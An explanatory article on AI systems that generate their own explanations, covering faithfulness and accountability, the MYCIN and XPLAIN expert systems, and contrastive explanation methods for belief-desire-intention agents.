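# AI systems that generate their own explanations by design

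## What a built-in explanation is and how it can be checked

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce an explanation as part of reaching a decision. A program that follows written rules can print the rule it applied. A robot that chooses among stored plans can report its goal and the facts it had on record when it chose. Engineers have built such systems since the medical expert systems of the 1970s, and later versions predict medical risk, classify images and generate text. Most modern machine-learning models instead compute their outputs using millions or billions of numbers set during training, and a person cannot follow that computation even with access to every number. These models are called opaque, or "black boxes", and researchers have developed separate methods to explain their outputs afterwards.

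The difference matters most when somebody has to check a decision, contest it or answer for it. A refused loan is a useful example because the decision is simple and the applicant has an obvious reason to ask about it.

### Explaining a decision

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) define an explanation as a description, in terms a person can understand, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. A general account of how the system works does not meet this definition. For example, a bank can publish its whole lending policy and an applicant may still not know why the bank refused their loan.

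The same group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists holds that a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions. What were the main factors in the decision? Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Why did two similar cases lead to different decisions, or two different cases lead to the same decision? For instance, a bank may properly consider income, but if it gives income more weight for one applicant than for a similar applicant, its decisions become hard to predict and trust.

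### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

Suppose a bank's model consists of two rules: refuse anyone with an income under 5,000, and refuse anyone without a job. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) study models of this form, called decision sets, in which one matching rule is enough for a refusal. An employed applicant with an income of 4,000 matches the income rule, and that rule is the explanation. The explanation is built in because the bank takes it from the same rules that produced the decision.

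A second bank uses an opaque model. Its engineers collect several thousand of the model's decisions and fit a short list of rules that gives the same answers most of the time. Their list may also contain "income under 5,000", and the letter to the applicant may be identical to the first bank's, even though the rule played no part in the refusal. This is a post-hoc explanation, which comes from a separate method applied to a model that was not built to explain itself. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) makes the same distinction between intrinsic interpretability, which concerns a model's design, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns analysis of an existing model.

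*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against imitation. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person given one explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Even an imitation that agrees more often may use different inputs from the original. For example, the second bank's model may rely on savings. If savings and income rise and fall together in the data, an imitation based on income will reproduce most of the refusals, but an applicant who finds a better-paid job and saves nothing will be refused again.

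Imitations have become much better since Rudin wrote. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra describe 32 models that predict the outcome of a stroke. It could only send invented patients to each model and read the predictions. The simpler models it wrote matched the originals with an average R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.959 for a conventional imitation fitted by an analyst. Rudin's worry about the rate of agreement is therefore somewhat weaker for data like these. However, the language model's versions were harder to read, with a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42.

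The worry about different inputs remains. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines open language models used as stand-ins for closed ones and compares their attributions, or how much of an output is credited to each input. Models with similar predictions or similar internal mechanisms could still have different attributions.

### Answers composed after the event

A person can read some models directly, such as the two loan rules or a short sum of points. The explanation is then the part of the model that applied. Other systems compose an explanation when somebody asks why they did something. This suits robots and software agents, whose behaviour depends on a long series of events that no single rule describes.

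*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a wheeled rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. Its decisions come from a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions from explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans it has committed to). On the way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, the rover's software interprets a sensor reading as an obstacle and stores the obstacle as a belief. This belief triggers a change of plan, and the rover goes to Waypoint C. Later the operator asks why it went to C instead of B. This is a contrastive question, one that names the alternative the asker had in mind. A component called the Explainer retrieves the belief and the change of plan, and replies that the sensors indicated an obstacle between A and B and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. Luckcuck and colleagues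 had not yet implemented this design.

This answer is a built-in explanation because the Explainer made it from the same belief and plan that the rover acted on. It is post hoc only in the everyday sense that the operator receives it after the rover has moved. Timing cannot separate built-in from post-hoc explanations, because a second model's guess about an opaque decision would be post hoc even if the model wrote it at the same instant as the decision.

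A BDI agent can explain an action afterwards if it has kept a record. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) report in their review, *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, that a log typically preserves the agent's past beliefs, goals and actions, and that an algorithm selects from it on request. The method in Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) also relies on a record, using the trace (the recorded sequence of what the agent did) and the conditions that held at the time. People often have no such record to consult when asked for their reasons afterwards, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that their answers are notoriously inaccurate.

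An answer composed from a log can leave out information, because the algorithm may select the wrong items or the log may be incomplete. To reduce this risk, Luckcuck and colleagues route all of the rover's information through one central component, since the Explainer can hardly account for a part of the machine that runs separately from it. The rover's belief may also be false. If the "obstacle" was a shadow, the answer correctly describes why the rover turned away, but the rover was wrong to turn. An operator who also receives the camera image can see both the reason for the turn and the mistake.

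### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. It is plausible if it convinces the reader, which is easier to achieve. *How do I fool you?* (2019) showed domain experts different explanations of the same opaque model, which used race and gender. Only 10% of those who saw an explanation listing race and gender trusted the model enough to deploy it. Experts who saw explanations that omitted both were very likely to trust it.

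A reader's approval therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires, at minimum, that a check be able to refute the explanation. Some methods fail a very crude check of this kind because they produce the same explanation after researchers replace the model's learned numbers with random ones. The paper also follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

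*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't require access to the model's internals. One observer sees only the model's answer, another sees the answer and its explanation, and both predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. If the explanation is faithful, it should improve the prediction. An observer who learns that the bank refused an applicant because their income was 4,000 will predict approval at 6,000, and anyone who can query the model can check that prediction.

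Built-in explanations can fail this test too. For example, both of the bank's rules apply to an applicant who earns 4,000 and has no job. "Income under 5,000" is a true reason for the refusal, but the same applicant would still be refused with an income of 6,000. Zhong and colleagues accept such an explanation as faithful if a notice warns that there may be other reasons. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) uses a stricter measure for graph neural networks, which are models that classify networks of linked items. It requires an explanation to be both sufficient (the prediction holds when everything else changes) and necessary (the prediction changes when the explanation's own content changes). The paper proves that, for some tasks, an explanation that highlights a minimal telltale part of the network scores zero on this measure. Because "faithful" can mean that an explanation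 gives one true reason or all of them, the applicant with no job needs to know which meaning the bank is using.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit recent list of conditions that a built-in explanation should satisfy. They are from Guide Labs, which builds and markets models with built-in explanations, so they have an interest in a definition that their own products can meet. But the conditions are specific enough for outsiders to test.

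For example, a loan-scoring model might add −3 for income, +1 for savings and −0.5 from a part of its computation that nobody has named. The total is −2.5, and the bank refuses any application that scores below zero.

- Nativeness: the named variables take part in the computation. The model must really add a quantity for income into the score. A label that another program attached afterwards would not do.
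- Agreement: the explanation predicts what happens when somebody changes a named variable. Without the −3 for income, the score should rise to +0.5, which means approval. A tester makes the change, runs the model and compares the two figures, and the gap must stay within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the changes are of a kind that the model met in training. If it never saw an application with the income left blank, its output for one shows how it handles unfamiliar input and little about the role of income.
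- Interpretation: the human names are accurate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable named "sports" that also carries information about gender. The arithmetic can be right while the name misleads, a fault known as concept leakage.
- Coverage: the named variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the model's builders report the remainder. A score with −0.1 from named variables and −2.4 from the unnamed part would still add up exactly, and it would explain almost nothing.

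Nativeness, agreement and validity concern cause and effect inside the model, while interpretation and coverage concern whether the human description is right and whether it explains much. The bank's two rules easily pass most of these checks because the model consists only of those rules. They could still fail on interpretation if the field called "income" held the whole household's income.

The definition does not set the tolerance or the minimum share, so a buyer or regulator learns very little from the term "inherently interpretable" until the builder states both numbers. Madsen and colleagues also limit their claim to specified questions about an output, and do not contend that a person could understand the whole model. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) requires broader coverage, with a valid description of every part of the model and of how the parts combine. It also distinguishes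 a model that can be explained from one that someone has explained, so a company could truthfully call its model explainable before doing most of the work of explaining it.

### What accountability asks of an explanation

Accountability is a duty to give an account of a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. This wording is based on a definition from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 work about the European Union, Bovens described a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only volunteering information. Openness alone is also not enough, because a document can be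 published without any particular forum scrutinising it.

*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) also defines accountability as answerability, and lists its goals as compliance, reporting, oversight and enforcement. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the definition to AI systems themselves and finds that people too often cannot question or sanction them. In the loan case, the natural actor to hold accountable is the bank, which can appear before a regulator and pay a fine. The bank can use the model's explanation when it accounts for the decision.

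To serve that purpose, an explanation must let people find an error, contest the decision, assign responsibility and check that the account is true.

Errors can lie in the inputs as well as in the reasoning. Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention a lender who refuses a loan without looking at the credit report, which an honest list of factors would expose. Post-hoc methods can also expose errors. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 models, and GPT-6 Astra found it in 69 of 72 runs, though a script written for the purpose found all 24. Of GPT-6 Astra's 1,089 checkable reports, 60% proved false or trivial when checked against the models. Most of those described something real but too small to count, and 15% of the checkable reports matched nothing in the models.

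The origin of the explanation matters more when someone contests a decision. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) calls a decision contestable when the affected person can examine the reasoning behind it, identify a specific point of disagreement and challenge that point. LIME and SHAP, two widely used post-hoc methods, produce only an approximation of that reasoning, made by a different system. If an applicant disputes the approximation, a bank can concede that it was off and still uphold the refusal. The bank can't defend the refusal that way if the applicant shows that the rule it applied rests on a wrong income figure.

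Leonelli makes the related argument that a list of influential inputs leaves nobody responsible for the reasoning. In the design Leonelli proposes, experts and legal authorities set the variables and assumptions beforehand and must authorise every revision, so a faulty assumption can be traced to the people who approved it. The rover's record helps assign blame in a similar way. Investigators can look at the sensors and the software that interprets them if the rover had a false belief about an obstacle, or at whoever wrote the plan if the rover chose a bad plan based on a correct belief.

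All of this depends on the explanation being true, and the applicant is usually the person least able to check it. Banks also have a commercial reason to reveal little, since a competitor could collect enough explanations to copy the model. Zhong and colleagues offer them a method that adds conditions that are true of the applicant but unnecessary for the refusal. A 19-year-old refused under the income rule might be told "income under 5,000 and age 20 or under". This meets their definition of a faithful explanation because it contains the whole rule that applied. But the applicant could wrongly conclude that the refusal will lapse at 21, and only someone who can read the rules or submit altered applications would discover the error.

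## MYCIN, an expert system that answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies knowledge collected from specialists. It advised physicians on treating serious infections. Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues built it at Stanford University in the 1970s, first for blood infections and later for meningitis. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (1978) describes three parts: a consultation program that asked about the patient and recommended drugs, an explanation program, and a program that specialists used to update the medical knowledge.

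When MYCIN asked a question during a consultation, the physician could type WHY, then type HOW to ask about any step in the answer. The explanation program generated its replies from the rules the consultation program was using, which makes them built-in explanations.

### From a goal to a question

MYCIN made medical judgements using if-then rules. Rule 037, for example, applies to an organism the laboratory has not yet identified. The rule has four conditions: the organism is Gram-negative (it does not retain a standard laboratory dye), it is rod-shaped, it can grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital. If all four hold, the rule concludes that the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

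The rule gives this conclusion a certainty factor of 0.8. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) defines a certainty factor as the strength of belief in the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. These numbers are not ordinary probabilities, and those for competing conclusions can add up to more than 1. In one consultation, MYCIN gave a certainty of 0.74 that an organism was *E. coli* and 0.7 that the same organism was *Bacteroides*. The figure for *E. coli* started at 0.3, the certainty the physician had given it, and three rules raised it to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74.

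MYCIN chose its questions by backward chaining, working back from a goal to the facts needed to reach it. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that draw conclusions about identity. One of these, Rule 003, requires the organism's category, so finding the category became a new goal. Rule 037 can supply the category, but it depends on whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. No rule could determine that, so MYCIN asked the physician.

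The program stored these steps in a "history tree". For each goal, the tree showed which rules the program had tried, whether each had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. Later software agents use the same kind of record, called a trace, to explain their actions.

### Asking WHY and HOW

Scott and colleagues print a consultation in which question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It then lists the three conditions of Rule 037 already established, the one still open, and the conclusion that would follow if that one were also met.

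When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN explains the next higher goal. It needs the category to identify the organism, and it displays Rule 003, which links the two. A physician could repeat the command to follow the chain up to the program's main goal.

HOW works in the other direction. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the reply cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 to that possibility and 0.2 to an organism that grows only without oxygen. The earlier reply had listed this property as established, so the physician learns that it was an uncertain inference only by typing HOW. When the physician asks how it knew that the organism was Gram-negative, MYCIN replies "You said so" and cites question 11. A physician who had mistyped the laboratory result could find the mistake there.

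MYCIN could also explain why it had rejected a possibility. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found the one rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and reported the condition that had failed. The rule required a round organism, and this one was rod-shaped.

These replies followed the rules closely because the builders had written every rule from a library of 60 standard components. Each component had an English template, so the program could translate the rule it actually applied, including any rule a specialist had just added. However, the explanation program relied on its programmers' understanding of how MYCIN decided when to try each rule, rather than on the code itself. If somebody had changed that code without updating the explanation program, MYCIN could have given a false account of why it tried one rule and skipped another.

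### The blinded evaluation

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested whether the program's prescriptions were good. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. The researchers collected ten prescriptions for each case. One was the treatment the patient had received, one came from MYCIN, and the others came from five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a junior hospital doctor and a medical student.

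Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program. They marked each one as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

The evaluators found MYCIN's prescription acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65%. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN prescribed a drug that worked against the organism in all ten cases, as did three of the five specialists. MYCIN received only two more acceptable ratings than the best specialist, so the result is better evidence that it matched the specialists on these cases than that it surpassed them.

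The evaluators often disagreed. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as had four of the evaluators. The other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's prescription unacceptable. A reason might have helped in a dispute like this, but the evaluators saw only prescriptions in a standard format, so the study did not test MYCIN's explanations. Yu and colleagues mention its ability to justify a recommendation only as a further feature that might help physicians.

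The team did not introduce MYCIN into clinics. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* attributes this mostly to practical problems, and adds that most physicians seemed satisfied with their own way of choosing antibiotics.

### What the rules left out

William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN project, put the explanations to a demanding test when he tried to teach medical students with them. His tutoring program, GUIDON, used MYCIN's rules as its course material. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reports that the explanations helped students surprisingly little.

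One of MYCIN's rules reads: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule exists because tetracycline, an antibiotic, accumulates in growing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth. MYCIN did not contain this reason, so a student who asked WHY could learn which rule the program was applying and which goal the rule served, but not why the rule was right.

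A trace shows which rules and facts led to the advice, while a justification gives grounds for accepting the rules themselves. MYCIN could produce only a trace. The specialists who supplied its rules may not have been able to justify them either, since Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct.

MYCIN's explanations also left out the reasons for the order of its questions. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It therefore considered alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroid treatment (Rule 543) for no medical reason. Elsewhere the order had a purpose, but MYCIN could not explain it. In many rules, the writers put "the infection is meningitis" before "the meningitis is bacterial" so that the program would go from the general diagnosis to the specific one.

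Even a correctly reported condition could mislead. The rule about alcoholism also requires the patient to be over 17, because its writers assumed that children are not alcoholics. The condition stops the program from asking about a child's drinking, but in the printed rule it looks like medical evidence about the bacteria. The certainty factors were also ambiguous. Clancey found that they combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider that cause when choosing treatment, so a physician who read "0.4" could not separate the two.

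Clancey wrote a program that supplied reasons for MYCIN's 40 rules on diagnosing bacterial meningitis. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that drinking weakens the patient's defences and can let organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs. These reasons could help a student understand the rule, but MYCIN had not used them to reach its conclusion.

A justification of this kind can also be false even when the rule works. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research later discredited the explanation, although the sign remained useful. Looking back, Clancey (1993) concluded in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that a written justification helps later readers work out why somebody wrote a rule and improve it, but does not prove the rule correct.

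Clancey's criticism depended on a strength of MYCIN, that anybody could read its rules and see what was missing. He and his colleagues used what they had learned to build a successor, NEOMYCIN, which stored the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts. This took many hours of work with the original authors, because the rules alone did not show what each condition was for.

### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a program

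William Swartout, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the same problem in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous in excess. When a user asked why the program needed the level of calcium in the blood, it replied that it was beginning therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The reply was accurate but did not explain what calcium had to do with the drug.

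*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) proposes that a program can't justify its steps because programmers use medical reasons to write the code but leave those reasons out of it. The program can still carry out the steps, just as a cook can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Programmers could attach a prepared English explanation to each step, but they might later change the code and forget to update the explanation.

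Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, wrote the advice program itself and recorded how it had done so. It started from causal facts and general principles about treatment. The facts included that high calcium, low potassium and too much digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over its pacing, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. One of the principles, meant to avoid drug poisoning, was to reduce the dose when the patient has a finding that can cause the same danger as the drug.

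XPLAIN searched the causal facts for findings that fit this principle. It found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a check for each into the advice program. It also recorded the principle and facts that produced each check.

When a user of the new program asked why it needed the potassium level, XPLAIN used this record to compose its answer. Both low potassium and digitalis can lead to ventricular fibrillation, so the program lowers the dose if potassium is low. If the user then asked the same question about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that mentioned the similarity to potassium.

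This justification is more closely tied to the advice than the reasons Clancey added to MYCIN's rules, because XPLAIN derived the dosing steps from the same facts and principle it cited. But XPLAIN could not justify the facts themselves, such as the claim that low potassium affects the heart in this way. If a fact had been wrong, the dose and its justification would both have been wrong but still consistent with each other. The method was also demanding because it required a system that could write programs. Swartout set aside several of the harder problems of automatic programming, and XPLAIN had reproduced major parts of the older digitalis program but not all of it.

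### An experiment with auditors

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) compared how these kinds of explanation affected professional users. Twenty practising auditors in a laboratory evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system that offered three types of explanation: a trace of its reasoning, a justification for that reasoning, and an account of its overall strategy.

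Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes towards the system the most. This fits Clancey's experience that people want to know more than which rule a program applied. However, the experiment used a simulated system and twenty participants from one profession, so it is weak evidence about physicians or other users.

It also measured whether auditors accepted the advice, not whether they could tell good advice from bad. Ye and Johnson expected similar results in other fields where decisions are important, depend on judgement and are hard to verify. There, a convincing justification for bad advice could do serious harm, because people have few other ways to discover the mistake.

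### Deciding whether to follow a rule

Suppose MYCIN rejects tetracycline for a seven-year-old with a life-threatening infection. A correct trace of its reasoning shows the physician the child's recorded age and the rule against the drug, so the physician can check both for mistakes.

The trace does not help the physician decide whether to make an exception for this child. The physician also needs to know that the rule exists to protect the child's teeth. Clancey uses this case to show when a doctor might deliberately break a rule, since the infection might kill the child and tetracycline will not. The physician could then defend the prescription to a colleague or an inquiry by weighing discoloured teeth against the danger of the infection. The claim that tetracycline discolours teeth would still need medical evidence from outside the program, because neither MYCIN's rules nor a justification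 stored beside them could show that it was true.

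## How a belief-desire-intention agent explains its choice of plan

MYCIN worked through its rules until it reached a conclusion about a patient. A robot or software agent has to choose between courses of action, often while its surroundings are changing, so an explanation of its behaviour should also cover the options it didn't choose. BDI agents suit this kind of explanation because programmers write the options in advance, along with the conditions for using each one.

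*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) traces the design to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described people as planning agents. In a program, beliefs are stored statements about the world, desires are goals, and intentions are the plans the agent has committed to.

### How an event leads to an intention

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) defines a plan as a trigger, a context condition and a body. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that brings its owner beer. In one of its plans, the trigger is the new goal that the owner has a beer. The context condition is that the fridge contains beer and the owner has not gone over a daily limit. In the body, the robot goes to the fridge,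 takes out a beer and hands it to the owner.

When the owner asks for a beer, the robot gets a new goal, which is an event. The robot looks up every plan whose trigger matches the event and checks each plan's context condition against its current beliefs. Plans that pass this check are applicable. The robot selects one of them as its intention and works through the steps in the plan's body. Each step is either an action, such as opening the fridge, or a smaller goal, such as being at the fridge. Each smaller goal starts another search for a plan.

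In most BDI systems, people write the plans beforehand, as Agiollo and Omicini note, and the agent only selects among them. An explanation can therefore compare the chosen plan with a known set of alternatives. Some of these failed the check, and others passed it but were not selected.

### The coffee agent

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues developed their explanation method in *Why Bad Coffee?* (2021) using the example of Jo, who wants coffee while visiting a university. A kitchen has a machine that makes free but bad coffee and needs a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has a machine in her office that makes good, free coffee, but Ann has to be there. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee.

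They arrange these options in a goal-plan tree, a diagram of an agent's goals, the alternative plans for each and the actions in each plan:

- Get coffee (choose one option)
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do these in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one option): the agent's own card, if it has one, or a colleague's card, if the colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
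    - Get coffee from the machine
  - Office coffee, if Ann is in: go to the office, get a pod, get coffee
  - Shop coffee, if the agent has money: go to the shop, pay, get coffee

Actions can have preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. The kitchen machine works only if the agent has a card and is in the kitchen. The agent can meet these preconditions by getting a card and walking to the kitchen.

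The method also uses preferences. The psychologist Bertram Malle argues that people explain their deliberate actions with desires, beliefs and "valuings", which express whether they like or dislike an action or its result. In the coffee example, a valuing is a preference for one option over another. Jo cares most about the quality of the coffee, then about saving money, then about distance.

### Why the agent got its own card

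In the 2026 paper on contrastive explanations, Winikoff works through a run of the coffee agent. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. A colleague's card is also available and the agent has money for the shop, but Ann is out. A user then asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

The procedure first moves up the tree from the action and collects the goals above it, which are to get a staff card, to get kitchen coffee and to get coffee. It leaves out any goal that only offers a choice between options, because the chosen option is more informative. For example, "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee". This leaves only the goal of getting kitchen coffee.

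The procedure then collects the conditions that made the action possible. These are the preconditions of the action and of any earlier actions, and the conditions attached to the options along the path. For example, the agent had its own card, and a staff card was available. The procedure leaves out preconditions that an earlier action made true, so an agent that had walked to the shop would not give "I was at the shop" as a reason for getting coffee there.

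Finally, the procedure examines the options the agent passed over. If an option's condition failed, the procedure records that failure as a reason. For example, the agent couldn't get office coffee because Ann was not in her office. If the condition held, the agent could have taken the option, so the procedure records a preference for the one it did take. The agent could have used a colleague's card, and it had money to buy coffee at the shop, so the procedure records that it preferred its own card and kitchen coffee.

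The full answer therefore has six factors: one goal, three beliefs and two preferences.

Some choices can be explained with fewer reasons. If the programmer specifies that the agent takes the first option whose condition holds, the procedure reports the failed conditions of the earlier options and doesn't need to report a preference. If the options are mutually exclusive, the chosen option's condition is enough, because it implies that the other conditions failed.

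### Preparation and failed attempts

The 2021 method includes two more kinds of reason. An agent may do something only because a later step requires it. Jo, for example, could add that getting the card was necessary for getting coffee in the kitchen. The method gives this reason when an action produces something that a later action needs and the later action can happen only after the earlier one. It also follows longer chains, in which one preparation makes another possible.

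Winikoff and colleagues wrote a program that turns the factors into English. When a user asks why the agent paid at the shop, the program replies that the agent had money, that the shop has the best coffee and quality matters most, that the agent needed to pay to get the coffee, and that it wanted shop coffee.

The other addition covers failure. Suppose Ann is in her office when Jo sets off for it but has left for a meeting by the time Jo arrives. Jo cannot get a pod, so the office plan fails. The agent returns to the nearest choice in the tree and tries the shop instead. When someone asks why, it says that it had money, that it prefers good coffee to bad, and that it tried and failed to get coffee from the office. Without the last reason, someone who saw Jo walk to the office first could not make sense of the route.

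### Adding "instead of a colleague's card"

The user may want to know why the agent got its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's. The colleague's card is then the foil, the alternative named in a contrastive question. Winikoff uses the foil to filter the full answer. In the notation below, D marks a desire, B a belief and V a valuing. The sign ¬ means "not", and the option to the right of < is preferred.

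| Factor in the full answer | Notation | Effect of adding "instead of a colleague's card" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | D: getKitchenCoffee | Removed, because both cards serve this goal |
| It had its own card | B: ownCard | Kept, because only this option needs it |
| A staff card was available | B: staffCardAvailable | Removed, because it applies to both cards |
| Ann was not in her office | B: ¬AnnInOffice | Removed, because it concerns where to get coffee |
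| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | V: getOthersCard < getOwnCard | Kept, because it decides between the cards |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | V: getShopCoffee < getKitchenCoffee | Removed, because it concerns where to get coffee |

The filter generally removes goals and conditions that lie above both actions in the tree, except for the choice where their paths separate, because that is where the agent decided between them. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that a person who asks about one action was not surprised by the ones before it.

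How much the rules filter out depends on the foil. If the user asks why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop, the two paths separate at the top of the tree and the rules keep all six factors, including Ann's absence, which is irrelevant to a choice between the kitchen and the shop.

People often have a foil in mind without naming it. When a user asks only "why?", the procedure uses as foils all the actions that could have been the first step of another option at a shared choice. In the coffee example, these are getting a colleague's card, going to the office and going to the shop. The procedure works out an answer for each foil and combines the answers, leaving out a factor only if every answer leaves it out. The combined answer again has six factors, and the user gets the short answer only by naming the colleague's card.

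### How much shorter the answers are

Winikoff measured how much smaller contrastive answers are than full answers on 1,000 random goal-plan trees. Each tree had at least 20 nodes, and each goal had two to five branches. Winikoff based these settings on the tree of a pancake-making robot from earlier research. For every action in a tree, a program generated a run that included the action, then compared the size of the full answer with that of the contrastive answer for each valid foil.

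As full answers grew beyond ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed about the same size, so the difference in length increased. Contrastive answers were also substantially shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics.

This is good evidence that naming a foil keeps answers short in large programs. But the result is about medians, and a particular foil may remove no factors, as the shop example shows. The random trees also contained meaningless conditions, so the test could only count the remaining factors. Checking whether those are the factors a person needs requires experiments with people.

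### Why the run needs time stamps

A goal-plan tree sets out what an agent can do, but the agent may do the same thing many times. A plan may also be recursive, meaning that one of its steps is the goal it serves. For example, a cleaning robot may check locations by moving to the next location and then checking locations again. The 2021 method did not represent time, so it could not distinguish one repetition from another.

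*AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) attaches a time to every goal, belief and preference in an explanation. The system takes these from the trace of a run, which includes each plan as the agent used it, with the particular objects and places filled in.

In one example, the cleaning robot moves to the next location at time 1 and picks up garbage at time 2. A user asks why it picked up the garbage at time 2. The answer includes the robot's belief that there was garbage at time 2 and its belief that there was none at time 1, which is why it had kept searching. Without the times, the robot would appear to give both "there was garbage" and "there was no garbage" as reasons for the same action. The answer also includes why the robot ruled out the alternative plan, to keep searching, at time 2: that plan's condition no longer held.

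A separate program, the explainer, receives reports from the running agent and uses them to answer questions. If asked why the robot picked up garbage at a time when it did not, the explainer returns an empty answer.

AgentSpeaX relies on several assumptions:

- The trace records the agent's beliefs, its actions, the plans it used and enough information about any preferences it applied.
- Each step appears in only one plan, or programmers give the duplicates different names.
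- The explainer uses preconditions and effects only if someone has made them explicit. It ignores internal actions, such as calculations inside the program, if nobody has modelled what they require or change and the trace does not show their effects.
- It can trace a belief back through simple rules, but not through recursive rules or rules that depend on something being absent.

Winikoff and colleagues argue that missing information makes an explanation less detailed but never incorrect. Each reason it gives is still correct, but the explanation can mislead if it omits the reason that mattered most. Suppose the cleaning robot ran an unmodelled calculation of its remaining battery and went straight to the bin because the battery was low. Its answer would correctly mention the garbage and the goal of taking it to the bin, but nothing in the answer would lead a reader to consider the battery.

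The demonstration was also limited because the team translated the robot's run into the explainer's format by hand. They had not finished the software that would convert the logs automatically.

### Finding the event that ruled out an option

Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* (2026) searches the log for the moment when the foil became impossible. In its version of the beer robot example, the robot has ordered beer online, and the owner asks why it did not get a beer from the fridge.

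Ex-Plan first identifies the plan that led to the order. It then searches the robot's other plans for one that includes getting a beer from the fridge, and compares the conditions of the two. Only the fridge plan requires beer to be available. Ex-Plan searches the log backwards for the last event that made this condition false. In this case, the event was the robot removing its belief that beer was available when it reached the fridge. The answer consists of this event, the selection of the ordering plan and the order itself.

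Davies and Esfandiari compare Ex-Plan with Winikoff's method, which would reduce four factors to one, that no beer was available. Ex-Plan finds the same condition but also gives the time and the event. The owner could use these to check whether the fridge was really empty or the robot had missed a bottle at the back.

Davies and Esfandiari call their method post-hoc because it analyses a log after the run, but its answers are built-in explanations, like those of the rover in the nuclear waste store. If several plans contain the foil, Ex-Plan picks the one whose conditions most resemble those of the plan the robot used, which may not be the one the owner had in mind.

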